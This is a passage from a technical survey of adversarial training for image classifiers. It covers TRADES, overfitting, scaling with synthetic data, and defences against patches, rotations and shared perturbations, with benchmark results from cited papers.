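$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p_θ(x) is the list of probabilities the classifier gives to the labels. The KL divergence measures how much two such lists differ and is zero if they are identical. The first term rewards accuracy on the unaltered image, and the second penalises any change in the prediction under attack. A larger β puts more weight on stable predictions.

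Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 before the attack and 0.6 after it. Training on attacked images alone gives a loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51. TRADES with β = 5 gives a loss of about 1.24, which is 0.105 for the unaltered image plus 5 × 0.226 for the change in the predicted probabilities.

The penalty does not depend on the correct label, so it can be computed for unlabelled images too. But if the classifier mislabels the unaltered image, the penalty encourages it to give the same wrong answer under attack. A classifier that gives every image the same answer has zero penalty, and only the first term discourages this. With ten search steps, Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for TRADES at 27 forward passes per update, nine times that of ordinary training.

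A larger β does not always make a classifier more robust. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a vision transformer, which splits an image into small squares and relates each one to all the others. As β rose from 2 to 6, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β = 3, then fell to 70.7%.

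TRADES does not always beat training on attacked images alone. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) compared the two methods on two networks, using an attack that maximises the negative margin. With a ResNet-18, TRADES was ahead by 1.0 percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With a larger network, it was behind by 3.5 and 2.8 points, respectively.

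### The sudden collapse of one-step training

Training with a single FGSM step takes about a fifth as much compute as training with ten PGD steps, but it can fail within a few hundred updates, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. At first, accuracy against both FGSM and PGD rises during training. Then accuracy against FGSM jumps, often above clean accuracy, while accuracy against PGD drops to almost zero. The FGSM-trained network described earlier, which withstood FGSM but not PGD, is an example.

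The collapse can't be detected from the training loss or clean accuracy. The training loss falls during the collapse because the network has become very good at withstanding FGSM. In the 2026 comparison, all four networks trained with FGSM ended with at most 0.01% accuracy against PGD. One of them classified 87.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 82.0% for the same kind of network trained with PGD.

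This is the gradient masking described earlier. The network learns a loss surface on which the single FGSM step causes no errors, although other points nearby still do. Training with attacks that take several gradient steps makes this much harder.

*Fast is better than free* (2020) starts FGSM from a random point and takes a step slightly longer than ε. It also checks the network against PGD during training and stops if accuracy collapses. The paper's network has a robust accuracy of 43.21% on CIFAR-10 according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack. This is close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network, which is larger and was trained with a multi-step attack.

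A random start may not prevent the collapse when the budget is larger. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) therefore penalises the network when its gradients at an image and at a random nearby point differ in direction. This addresses the bending directly, and the network reaches 43.93%. Using two or three steps is simpler but takes more computation.

### Overfitting late in training

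Training with several attack steps can fail more slowly, through robust overfitting. Robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images, but on new images it peaks and then declines, often soon after the first cut in the learning rate. The PGD-trained network in the earlier comparison with BETA lost more than six points of robust accuracy between its peak and the end of training. Clean accuracy on new images may still improve during the decline, so researchers need to attack held-out images throughout training to detect the overfitting.

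Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Wu and colleagues describe a leading recipe that sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them with 40 steps of PGD after every epoch (normally one pass through the training set), and keeps the weights with the best result. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) combined early stopping with ordinary PGD training and reached 53.42% on RobustBench, compared with 53.08% for TRADES. This suggests that stopping at the right time can help about as much as a better loss function, although the early-stopped network was also larger.

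Label smoothing and weight averaging help too, but more data helps most. Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer for 1,000 epochs with different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a generative model. They used the final weights each time, without early stopping:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (40-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
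| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

When trained on only the 50,000 real images, the network saw each one about 1,000 times. The generated set had 50 million images, so the network saw few of them more than once. Early stopping would probably have narrowed the gap, because the first row includes any damage from robust overfitting.

### Synthetic images and the best results on CIFAR-10

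The table shows how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen at an L∞ budget of 8/255. All scores are from AutoAttack or a slightly stronger test.

| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | additional photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | additional photographs and a much larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
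| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, 50 million synthetic images | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Most of the gains since TRADES have come with more data and larger networks. RobustBench allows a fairly direct comparison for data, because the 2020 project also trained the same type of network without the additional photographs. That version reached 57.14%, so the photographs added almost nine points. The 2021 project trained networks of three sizes on 100 million synthetic images. The smallest reached 58.50%, the middle one 63.38% and the largest 66.10%.

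The synthetic images come from generative models trained on CIFAR-10. They contain little information beyond what was in the original photographs, but they give the classifier millions of different examples to fit. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%, also above the previous record.

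In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network still ranked first on RobustBench. The runner-up originally scored 75.28%, but a better attack reduced this to 73.10%. Wu and colleagues' network is not on the leaderboard. They trained it for 10,000 epochs, and the same network reached only 72.17% after 2,000, so its lead over the 2024 record depends on very long training.

Results on CIFAR-100 are much lower. The best entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66%, and Wu and colleagues report 44.07%.

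### A billion captioned photographs

ImageNet pictures usually have 224 by 224 pixels, about 50 times as many as CIFAR-10 pictures have, so each search step takes far more computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train on more than a billion images. The largest network, with about a billion parameters, reached 71.0% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the previous best. Its clean accuracy was also higher, 83.9% versus 78.9%.

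The AdvXL method saves compute by doing most of the training in a first stage that uses small images, with 84 or 112 pixels per side, and only one or two PGD steps. A much shorter second stage uses full-size images and three steps. In a test on a smaller network, the first stage alone gave 39.3% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, and adding the second stage raised this to 52.5%. Using three steps instead of one in the first stage did not change the final accuracy.

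Most of the images came from the web with captions instead of labels. Wang and colleagues used a fixed text model to turn each caption into a vector, and trained the image network to produce a vector for each image close to its caption's vector. The attack changes the pixels to move the image's vector away from the caption's.

Making networks larger improved robustness more when there was more training data. When Wang and colleagues trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, a network with about twice as many parameters as the next smaller one had only 0.2 points higher robust accuracy. With about ten times as many images, the gap was 2.2 points. Robust accuracy was still rising at the largest scale they tried. The biggest network took about 12 times as much computation as the previous record holder, and they estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much with full-size images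 and strong attacks throughout.

### How far more computation would go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much more robustness such scaling could bring on CIFAR-10. They carried out 238 training runs with eight sizes of WideResNet, a common type of convolutional network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training sets had 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from seven generators of different quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula that researchers also use for language models:

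$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, while E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. In this version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images match the statistics of real ones. The formula accurately predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit.

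With good synthetic images, the best use of extra computation is to enlarge the network and the training set at about the same rate. With a hundred times more computation, the network should be about nine times larger and the training set about 11 times larger. The formula also implied that the network that held the record in 2023, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

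In the long-range forecast, robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited images as good as real ones. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times more than the paper's best network used. That much computation would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, because small errors in the fitted exponents would change the forecast enormously. The forecast also applies only to WideResNets trained this way, and Wu and colleagues' vision transformer has already shown that another type of network can do better. The forecast is a good reason to look for better methods instead of only adding computation, as Bartoldson and colleagues also conclude, but the 90% limit might not apply to those methods.

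### Attacked images that also fool people

A limit of 90% would make sense if about a tenth of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled each altered image and rated their confidence as low or high. The team members also labelled the unaltered versions.

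On average, people labelled 64% of the altered images correctly, 25 percentage points less than for the unaltered ones. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%. GPT-4's would have been 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an altered image valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. For 39% of these, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, and the attack had often produced a clear picture of something else. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

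Tramèr and colleagues had found the same problem in MNIST, but photograph classifiers were not yet robust enough to show it clearly. Attacks on ordinary networks mostly add patterns that are meaningless to people, but an attack on a robust network has to change what the picture seems to show.

The human estimate is rough because it comes from only three researchers, a small and unusual sample. They also missed about one in nine of the unaltered images, so some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise before the attack. The attacks targeted the network, so the human figure of 90.46% does not measure how well people would withstand changes designed to fool them. The close match with the forecast could be partly a coincidence.

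### Where robust classifiers still differ from people

Two studies from 2026 found that robust classifiers and people classify images very differently when the images are not close to ordinary photographs.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. They used a generative network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and searched for lists whose pictures one classifier confidently labeled as, say, a golden retriever and the other as a container ship. With four classifiers and eight categories, they made 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

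Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made so that it and another classifier would disagree. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers' average had to be 50%, because each choice a person made agreed with exactly one of the two classifiers being compared. No classifier agreed with people much more often than the rest, although that was possible.

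A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more closely. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training only controls a classifier's answers within a small distance of the training images, and many of their images lie well outside that range.

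In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) generated many images that a classifier confidently assigned to one class, then measured how many independent directions the images varied in. They made each image by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the classifier gave the class a probability above 90%.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions. For the most robust networks, it varied in about 250. Real photographs of one class vary in only about ten by the same measure. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with fewer directions. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set spread across as many directions as the ordinary network's comes close to every image, which would explain why a small change is enough to reach the wrong class.

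Their measurements fit this explanation but do not prove it. An ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, so the final images vary in almost as many directions as the noise they started from. A high number of directions may therefore be another sign of the network's sensitivity to small changes rather than its cause. Most of the final images still looked like noise, but for a few classes in the most robust networks, the search produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

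### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers seldom say how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected this information for nearly all of the 186 models on RobustBench. If there was no published figure for exactly the same network, he used a similar one. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, with the number of models in brackets:

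| Test | All matches | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 8/255 | 7.59 (96) | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 | 3.50 (20) | 4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ budget 8/255 | 17.47 (38) | 13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, L∞ budget 4/255 | 8.52 (30) | 8.52 (30) |

The figure for CIFAR-100 is the least certain, because only ten models have an exact match. The averages also include many older models. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, less than two points below the 95.34% that Bunzel uses for a similar large network with ordinary training. But some of the robust models were trained on millions of extra images, which might have made an ordinary network more accurate too. With equal data, adversarial training could reduce clean accuracy by more than the table shows.

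Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary network fails on every attacked image, as the undefended one on RobustBench does, and all errors are equally bad. If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by g points and gives a robust accuracy of r, it reduces total errors once attackers alter more than g/(g + r) of the images. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average drop is 7.59 points and the average robust accuracy is 53.44%, so the threshold is about 12%. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network, it is about 2%.

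Theory suggests that much of the accuracy lost to adversarial training may be avoidable. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved that, for two-label problems in which the classifier can take any form, adversarial training moves the ideal decision boundary by at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth. An earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input dimensions. That bound is useless for images because the factor ε^(1/(d+2)) is 0.999 when d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255.

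The theorem doesn't contradict the toy example behind TRADES, because it keeps the problem fixed while ε shrinks, whereas the labels in the toy example always alternate at the scale of ε. The theorem is also little guide to how much accuracy real networks lose through adversarial training, since its finite-data version requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension, far more than any image collection could provide.

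### Between the average and the worst case

Some users care more about random faults, such as sensor noise, than about attackers. For them, the relevant measure is probabilistic robustness, the chance that a classifier withstands a random change drawn from a given distribution. Training on random noise targets this probability directly, but the noise rarely includes the changes that cause errors. Probabilistic adversarial training, a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, searches for harmful changes but gives the most extreme ones less weight.

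For each training image x, the method draws an altered image x′ with a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\big(c_2\,L(\theta, x', y) \;-\; c_1\,\|x'-x\|_2^2\big)$$

The distribution assigns higher probability to altered images that have a high loss and are close to the original, and the constants c₁ and c₂ set the balance between the two. The program samples from this distribution by taking gradient steps and adding random noise at each one. It then weights each altered image's loss L by a factor proportional to exp(−c₂L), which reduces the influence of the images with the highest loss.

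With these weights and many altered images for each original, the training gradient converges to the one for ordinary noise training. The search for harmful changes then only makes the estimate of the average more efficient. In practice, Zhang and colleagues use one altered image per original and replace c₂ in the weights with a much smaller number, such as 0.001. Training then stays closer to the harmful changes, and the results fall between the two objectives. These are the figures for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

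| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under large random changes | Accuracy against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 16.36% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 77.03% | 45.80% |
| Probabilistic | 82.44% | 80.62% | 32.53% |

The probabilistic method scored 3.6 points higher than PGD training under random changes but 13.3 points lower against PGD attacks. The trade-off was better for a larger network on CIFAR-100, which scored 8.1 points higher under random changes and 6.8 points lower against PGD attacks.

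It is less clear that the weights cause the gains. With a factor of 0.001, an image whose loss is five units higher gets only 0.5% less weight. Removing the weights lowered the larger CIFAR-100 network's score under random changes by 3.1 points but made no difference to the ResNet-18 on the same data. The main comparison also leaves out plain noise training, which takes much less computation and optimizes the same average.

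## Training image classifiers against patches, warps and shared perturbations

Training against patches, warps and shared perturbations uses the same loop as training against pixel changes, but the search is over settings φ, such as a rotation angle or the position and contents of a patch. The network trains on the transformed image T(x; φ), using harmful settings found by the search and the original label. Gradient search works well for the contents of a patch but badly for rotations, so each type of perturbation needs its own compromise between a thorough search and a fast one.

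### Stickers on stop signs

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) aimed to protect classifiers from stickers on road signs and patterned eyeglass frames. As a simple stand-in for both, they trained on images with a single rectangle, placed anywhere and filled with any pattern. For each training image, they chose the rectangle's position with the grey-patch grid search described earlier, then ran PGD on the pixels inside. A faster version ranks the positions by the size of the gradient inside the rectangle and tries only the top few.

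The main experiment used a small network that classified 32-by-32 images of 16 kinds of American road sign, with 7-by-7 rectangles. The test attack used 1,000 steps to optimise the colours of several small stickers at fixed places on 40 stop signs.

| Training | Clean accuracy, all signs | Accuracy on attacked stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.69% | 25% |
| PGD, with the L∞ budget raised in stages to 16/255 | 96.95% | 42.5% |
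| Gaussian noise, with a vote over noisy copies of each test image | 98.22% | 62.5% |
| Rectangles, full grid | 92.51% | 90.5% |
| Rectangles, positions ranked by gradient | 95.82% | 84% |

The stickers differ in shape from the training rectangle, so the network did not just learn to ignore one familiar pattern. But the test set is very small, with each sign counting for 2.5 percentage points, and the table shows the best settings for each method. The other 14 combinations of rectangle shape, search and number of steps reached 71% to 88.5%, which is also better than the other methods. All the stickers were digital, which should make the attack easier than with printed ones.

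The full-grid version lost six points of clean accuracy. One likely reason is that a rectangle can cover the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another, and the image then no longer shows which label is correct.

Wu and colleagues also trained a face classifier for ten people on pictures with rectangles covering 10% of their area, without lowering its accuracy on clean pictures. With a patch covering 15% of the picture, its accuracy was 97.2%, compared with 19.4% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy fell to 81.2% with a 20% patch and 24.2% with a 25% patch, so its robustness extended only somewhat beyond the training size. This was an easy test, though, because the attack used one patch for many faces and placed it at random.

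### Searching for the location of a patch

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, tested against patches made separately for each image. They used 8-by-8 patches, which cover 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 image, and kept them out of the central 10-by-10 square to avoid hiding the object. After each PGD step on the patch's contents, their search tests two-pixel moves and keeps the one that raises the loss most. One version tests all four directions, and a faster version tests one at random.

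They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, using 25 search steps and an equal mix of clean and patched images. The robust accuracies below were measured against an attack that tries all four directions, with up to 1,000 steps and 33 random starts in total.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Traffic signs, clean | Traffic signs, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
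| None | 90.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Random contents, random place | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
| Optimised contents, fixed place | 89.9% | 14.9% | 97.9% | 6.1% |
| Optimised contents, random place | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Optimised contents, one direction tried | 91.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| Optimised contents, four directions tried | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

Optimising the patch's contents matters most. Training on patches with random contents gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10, while optimised contents at random locations gave 36.7%. Searching for the location as well added another 18 points on CIFAR-10 and six on traffic signs.

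The benefit of the location search on CIFAR-10 appears only under a strong attack. With 50 steps and three starts, training with random locations gave 74.3% and training with the four-direction search gave 75.6%. Robust accuracy was still falling as the attacks got longer, so even the figures in the table may be too high.

The location search also takes more computation, which might be better used to optimise the patch's contents. When Rao and colleagues allowed each method 50 forward passes per image, random placement reached 64.3% on CIFAR-10 and the four-direction search 43.5%. This comparison favours random placement, which also got 50 backward passes while the four-direction search got ten. But random placement's 64.3% is also higher than the 54.9% in the table, which took 125 forward and 25 backward passes. On traffic signs, the one-direction search did better than random placement,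 89.6% to 80.0%. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

None of the searches noticeably lowered clean accuracy. Keeping patches out of the centre probably helped, since Rao and colleagues saw a significant drop when patches could cover it.

They also attacked the four-direction network with one patch shared by all images and aimed at a single label. The network classified 90.9% of the images correctly, compared with 54.9% when each image had its own patch. The face classifier might also do much worse against patches made for each face.

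### The worst of ten rotations

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) compared two ways to train classifiers against rotations and shifts. Random augmentation applies one random rotation and shift to each training image. Worst-of-ten training creates ten randomly rotated and shifted versions of each image, runs the network on all ten and trains on the one with the highest loss. They estimated that this makes training about six times slower.

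The training rotations and shifts were not chosen with gradients because the loss has many poor local maxima as the angle and shift vary. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.7%, while the worst of ten random draws lowered it to 20.1%.

The attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its width and height. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under all 775 combinations of rotation and shift on a grid.

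| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one random change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| | Random | 99.53% | 99.35% | 95.79% |
| | Worst of ten | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| | Random | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| | Worst of ten | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
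| | Random | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| | Worst of ten | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

Random augmentation is nearly as good as worst-of-ten training on MNIST. On ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy by ten points and raised robust accuracy by only 1.5 points, while worst-of-ten training raised robust accuracy by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy.

Training on the worst of ten random draws finds harmful changes more often than random augmentation does. If 5% of the allowed changes fool the network on some image, random augmentation trains on a harmful one 5% of the time. The worst of ten draws is harmful 40% of the time, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40. Ten draws still usually miss rarer failures. If only one change in 1,000 is harmful, they find one about 1% of the time, so the network can still fail on many images at a few angles that a grid search will find.

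Rotating an image can push parts of it out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated some tests with a black border wide enough to keep everything visible. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network still scored only 6.6%, so missing content does not explain most of the errors.

Taking a vote over the network's predictions on several randomly rotated copies of each test image improved robustness further. Together with worst-of-ten training, voting raised robust accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Voting alone does not reliably help, and it lowered the ordinary MNIST network's robust accuracy from 26% to 19%.

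Another approach penalises a network when its output changes under a rotation or shift. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) compares this training with networks designed to be partly invariant to such changes. As the title indicates, the training can be enough to make a standard network both more accurate and more robust.

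### One perturbation for a group of images

An attacker who puts a film over a camera lens must use the same δ for every picture. The matching training objective has the maximum outside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\,\big]$$

Ordinary adversarial training minimises an upper bound on this worst-case loss, because an attacker who may choose a new δ for every image can choose the same one each time. It therefore also protects against shared perturbations, but it may give up more clean accuracy than necessary. Solving the new objective directly would require finding a perturbation that works on a large collection of images before every weight update, which would take too long.

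Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, found a compromise. They split each training batch into groups of s images and use PGD to compute one perturbation for each group, following the group's average gradient. With s = 1, this is ordinary adversarial training. Let R_s be the average loss when every group gets its own worst perturbation. Merging pairs of groups cannot raise this loss, because the two separate groups could already have used the same perturbation. This gives

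$$R_1 \;\ge\; R_2 \;\ge\; R_4 \;\ge\; \dots \;\ge\; R_{\text{shared}}$$

where R_shared is the loss under the worst single perturbation for all images. Larger groups thus give a tighter bound, and the computation stays the same because each image still needs one forward and one backward pass per search step. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 189 seconds with or without groups, while two earlier defences against shared perturbations took more than 3,000 seconds.

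The search also caps each image's loss at −ln 0.2, so it gains nothing by pushing the probability of the correct label below 20%.

Mummadi and colleagues did not report robust accuracy at a fixed budget. They looked for the smallest L∞ budget at which one shared perturbation made the network misclassify 75% of images, leaving 25% robust accuracy. These are some of their results for a large network on 200 ImageNet classes:

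| Training | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Budget that causes 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 77.57% | 8.4/255 |
| One perturbation per image | 2/255 | 74.83% | 20.2/255 |
| One perturbation per image | 4/255 | 71.84% | 23.9/255 |
| One perturbation per 32 images | 4/255 | 76.41% | 17.4/255 |
| One perturbation per 32 images | 6/255 | 75.22% | 19.7/255 |
| One perturbation per 32 images | 10/255 | 72.74% | 25.6/255 |

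Training tripled the perturbation budget an attacker needed, while clean accuracy fell by about five points. Most of this gain comes from adversarial training in general. At a clean accuracy of about 75%, training with individual perturbations worked as well as training with shared ones, and shared perturbations did better only at lower clean accuracy. The advantage of shared perturbations was clearer on CIFAR-10. With groups of 64, the budget rose from 14.9/255 to 44.1/255 while clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 89.9%. Individual perturbations gave a budget about 5/255 lower at the same clean accuracy.

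These budgets are all upper limits, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation that works. They are also noisy. In one series of networks trained on individual perturbations, the measured budget fell from 23.9/255 to 13.9/255 as the training budget rose. Perturbations of 44/255 are plainly visible, and Mummadi and colleagues found that perturbations at the largest training budgets could hide the object completely.

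Training on shared perturbations protects less against individual perturbations than ordinary adversarial training does. Mummadi and colleagues found this in networks that label every pixel of a street scene. To make the network output a chosen false scene using a shared perturbation, an attacker needed a budget of 111.7/255 after shared training and 62.5/255 after ordinary adversarial training. Using an individual perturbation, the attacker needed 5.9/255 after shared training and 11/255 after ordinary adversarial training. Their explanation is that an individual perturbation can erase edges in the picture it was made for, while a shared one can only add patterns because it has to work on pictures the attacker has not seen.

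In the same year, Shafahi and colleagues proposed keeping a single perturbation throughout training and updating it along with the weights. Mummadi and colleagues questioned whether such a perturbation would stay effective as the network changes.

### Penalising the directions that attacks use

Attacks that differ from image to image may still share a typical structure, such as a tendency to change neighbouring pixels together. *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (Roth, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) introduces structured gradient regularisation, which measures this structure and makes the network less sensitive to changes that share it. The network never trains on the attacked images.

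The derivation starts from training on random noise. Let δ be a random change with mean zero and covariance Σ = E[δδᵀ], whose entries record how strongly each pair of pixel values changes together. For small changes, a second-order expansion of the loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The first-order term drops out because δ has mean zero. With cross-entropy, L = −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct label. Differentiating twice gives

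$$H \;=\; g\,g^\top - \frac{\nabla^2 p_y}{p_y}, \qquad g = \nabla_x L$$

If the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels, the last term averages to zero. Weighting it by p_y and adding over all labels gives the second derivative of Σ_y p_y, which is always 1. What remains is a penalty on the gradient:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,L(\theta,x,y) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\; g^\top \Sigma\, g\,\Big]$$

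The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Isotropic noise changes every pixel independently by the same typical amount, so Σ = σ²I. The penalty is then proportional to ‖g‖² and does not depend on the direction of g.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and the noise added to each has variance 1. If the noise is uncorrelated between the pixels, the penalty gᵀΣg/2 is 1 for both the gradient (1, 1) and the gradient (1, −1). If the noise has a correlation of 0.9, the penalty is 1.9 for the first gradient and 0.1 for the second. Training then mostly reduces the network's sensitivity to both pixels brightening or darkening together.

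Roth and colleagues estimate Σ from FGSM or PGD perturbations and update it during training. For CIFAR-10, the full matrix has more than nine million entries, so they replace it with a function of the distance between two pixels. They find that attack perturbations are correlated only over short distances, much shorter than in the photographs.

In one test, researchers drew 100 samples of noise with the same correlations as CIFAR-10 photographs and kept the worst sample for each image. Accuracy was 65.8% with the structured penalty, 57.9% with training on the noise itself, 48.7% with the isotropic penalty and 46.5% with ordinary training. The structured penalty helps a lot when the network will face noise with a known, long-range structure.

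The structured penalty did not help against PGD with a budget of 8/255. The network trained with it had a clean accuracy of 84.2% and a robust accuracy of 10.0%, no better than the 11.2% of an ordinary network. PGD training gave 77.7% clean and 40.5% robust accuracy, and the best CIFAR-10 networks now reach about 75% robust accuracy at this budget. With a smaller budget of 4/255 and penalties that reduced clean accuracy more, the structured versions reached 46.5% to 48.1% robust accuracy. The isotropic penalty reached 46.7%, so the structure still made little difference, as expected, since a covariance with only short-range correlations is close to the isotropic one.

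The derivation also leaves out the main effect of an attack because it treats δ as independent of the image, which makes the first-order term gᵀδ average to zero. An attacker chooses δ to follow each image's gradient, so for an FGSM step gᵀδ equals ε‖g‖₁, which is never negative. A covariance matrix averaged over many images loses this link between the perturbation and the gradient.

### When random changes are enough

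Random augmentation is a reasonable choice when no attacker chooses the changes, as when people happen to take photographs at an angle. The rotation table covers this case in its column for accuracy under one random change. On CIFAR-10, random augmentation raised this accuracy from 60.9% to 90.9%, and worst-of-ten training added only 1.4 points. On ImageNet, worst-of-ten training beat random augmentation by 4.6 points even for accidental rotations.

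If someone might choose the changes deliberately, it helps to train with random augmentation first, then compare accuracy under random changes with accuracy under a thorough search for harmful ones. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, the gap was 4 percentage points on MNIST, 32 on CIFAR-10 and 36 on ImageNet. A small gap means few harmful settings remain, so searching for them during training would add little. This check works only if the search is thorough, which is much easier for the three numbers that define a rotation and shift than for the contents of a patch.

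*Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders, 2020) makes a stronger case for random changes. The researchers trained a large network on five image datasets with random elastic warps, waves, dark rings that hide part of the image, and three other effects. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on four of the five datasets, but training with warps, waves or rings lowered it on none. These three effects also improved accuracy on most kinds of change not used in training, including small adversarial ones.

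But Gulshad and colleagues set the strength of every change, including the adversarial ones, so that it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by only ten percentage points, whereas a normal PGD attack lowers it to almost zero. Their results support using random warps to protect against many kinds of mild change. This is compatible with Rao and colleagues' finding that training on patches with random contents gives almost no protection against optimised patches.

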